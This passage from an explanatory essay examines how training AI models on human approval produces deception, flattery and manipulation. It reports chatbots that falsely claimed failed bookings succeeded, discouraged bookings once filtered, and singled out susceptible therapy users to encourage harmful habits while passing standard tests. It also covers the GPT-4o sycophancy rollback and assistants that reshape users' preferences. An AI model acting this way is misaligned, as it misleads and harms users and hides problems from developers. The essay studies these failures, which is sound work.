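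The critics corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the test with people. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, but they didn't retrain that model. No published study appears to have repeated the human test with these faults fixed, or with a current model.

The raters in the original study did make mistakes, and the two studies together agree with the airline result that training rewards work that looks right when the judge can't see whether it is right. Giving raters and predictors the source document helps a great deal when they can use it in the time available, but not when the work is something nobody can check in ten minutes. Developers increasingly want to train models on that kind of work.

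### Learning whom to please

A model can also raise its approval by deceiving or manipulating the person who gives it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots over several rounds on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to give poor feedback if the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say the booking had gone through. It also learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

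In another task, people discussed their problems with a therapy chatbot. Most approved of sensible advice, but some approved when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit, such as taking drugs. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from what they had told it about themselves. It encouraged their habits and gave everyone else normal advice.

A developer who watches average approval would have trouble noticing the harmful advice. If the advice raises approval from 30% to 90% among the 2% of users who are susceptible, overall approval rises by 1.2 points, which looks like a small improvement. Standard tests for flattery and abusive language didn't detect the problem either, since the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as the original.

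The team tried having a separate model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then discouraged people from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice but made the chatbot look better on the standard tests. So using a separate model as the judge doesn't prevent the subtle kinds of influence that the judge misses, and training pushes the chatbot towards them.

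Williams and colleagues argue that paid raters are safer than users in one respect, because a chatbot usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer and so can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as a liking for confident answers. The study had no real users, and the team admits that some of its simulated feedback was unrealistic. But the therapist result depends on only a few people responding as the simulation assumes, which seems plausible.

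### The flattering update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

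The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that something felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

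The episode shows that approval can rise while a product gets worse, but the cause is less certain. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check, but it hasn't published a test of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. The company promised to test for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when users approve. The second promise relies on testers noticing faults they may not have a name for yet.

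Flattery extends beyond that update. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which 11 models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisers did. The models backed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts.

But approval may not be the main source of flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Some of the results are below, in per cent. Higher scores mean more flattery.

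| Test | Model | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | SmolLM3 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | SmolLM3 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

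Most of the flattery was there before preference training began. Across three tests and three models, preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, and it came after a stage that used no human approval and rewarded answers that software could check.

This is good evidence that developers should also look for flattery in their example answers. It is weaker evidence about repeated rounds of feedback, because these developers trained on fixed sets of preferences, whereas OpenAI and Williams and colleagues retrained on users' reactions to the latest version. The models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

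### Whose approval counts, before or after?

All the failures so far involve questions that have a right answer in principle, such as whether a flight is cancelled. The harder case is a system that changes what a person wants, so that she approves sincerely and with full knowledge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the developer has trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

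In a second example, an assistant can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first one scores −100 by his own judgement, but it also turns him into someone who enjoys them, so each later one scores 100. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an assistant that adds up his approval at each step will convert him. Over one step the total would be −100, and the assistant would have no reason to do it.

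Training for a shorter period removes that incentive but not others. Clickbait, for example, is rewarded immediately, and the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement should count and find a fault in each.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making people easier to please, as with Bob |
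| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | The machine holds people to views they might outgrow |
| The person they would have become without the machine | The machine can't help them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, provided the machine doesn't alter how they change | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person's immediate reaction only | Clickbait still pays, and the machine can't plan ahead |
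| One version of the person, chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose |
| Every version of the person | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

The last rule is the most cautious. It accepts a policy only if

value of the policy ≥ value of doing nothing, for every version of the person

A tutor might pass if the pupil would be glad of the lessons both before and after taking them. With Bob, the assistant could pass only by leaving him alone, because one version of him wants the conspiracy theories and the other doesn't.

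Serving a person's original wishes can also change that person in ways they regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, but if his assistant helps him become one, he will find that he hates it. An assistant that follows only his original ambition will keep encouraging him anyway.

Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary training on approval is closest to using a person's final judgement, because people rate an answer after reading it. Retraining the predictor doesn't necessarily help. If the system has already changed its users, the new verdicts will come from those changed users, and the retrained predictor will learn that they approve. Fresh raters offer some protection because the system hasn't influenced them, which also makes them useful for blind checks, but they can't say what Alice wanted before she used it.

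As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in total and at each step. These limits would at least prevent a rapid conversion like Bob's. But they don't distinguish a good argument from a manipulative one that moves someone equally far, and a developer would have to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns of the opposite danger, that systems tied to people's past preferences could slow changes in a whole society's values.

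Any such rule needs a way to tell good changes in judgement from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, developers have to find out why. A later judgement may deserve more weight if the person has since thought the question through, and less if they have stopped considering some of the information.

The same question applies to the manager's figures. After a year of reports without them, she may no longer ask for them. Perhaps she found that she never used them, in which case the assistant should leave them out, or perhaps she has lost the habit of checking claims against numbers. The developer could show her an old report with the figures restored and ask which version she would rather have had. Her answer would be better evidence than her silence, but a year of reading the assistant's reports may have influenced it too.
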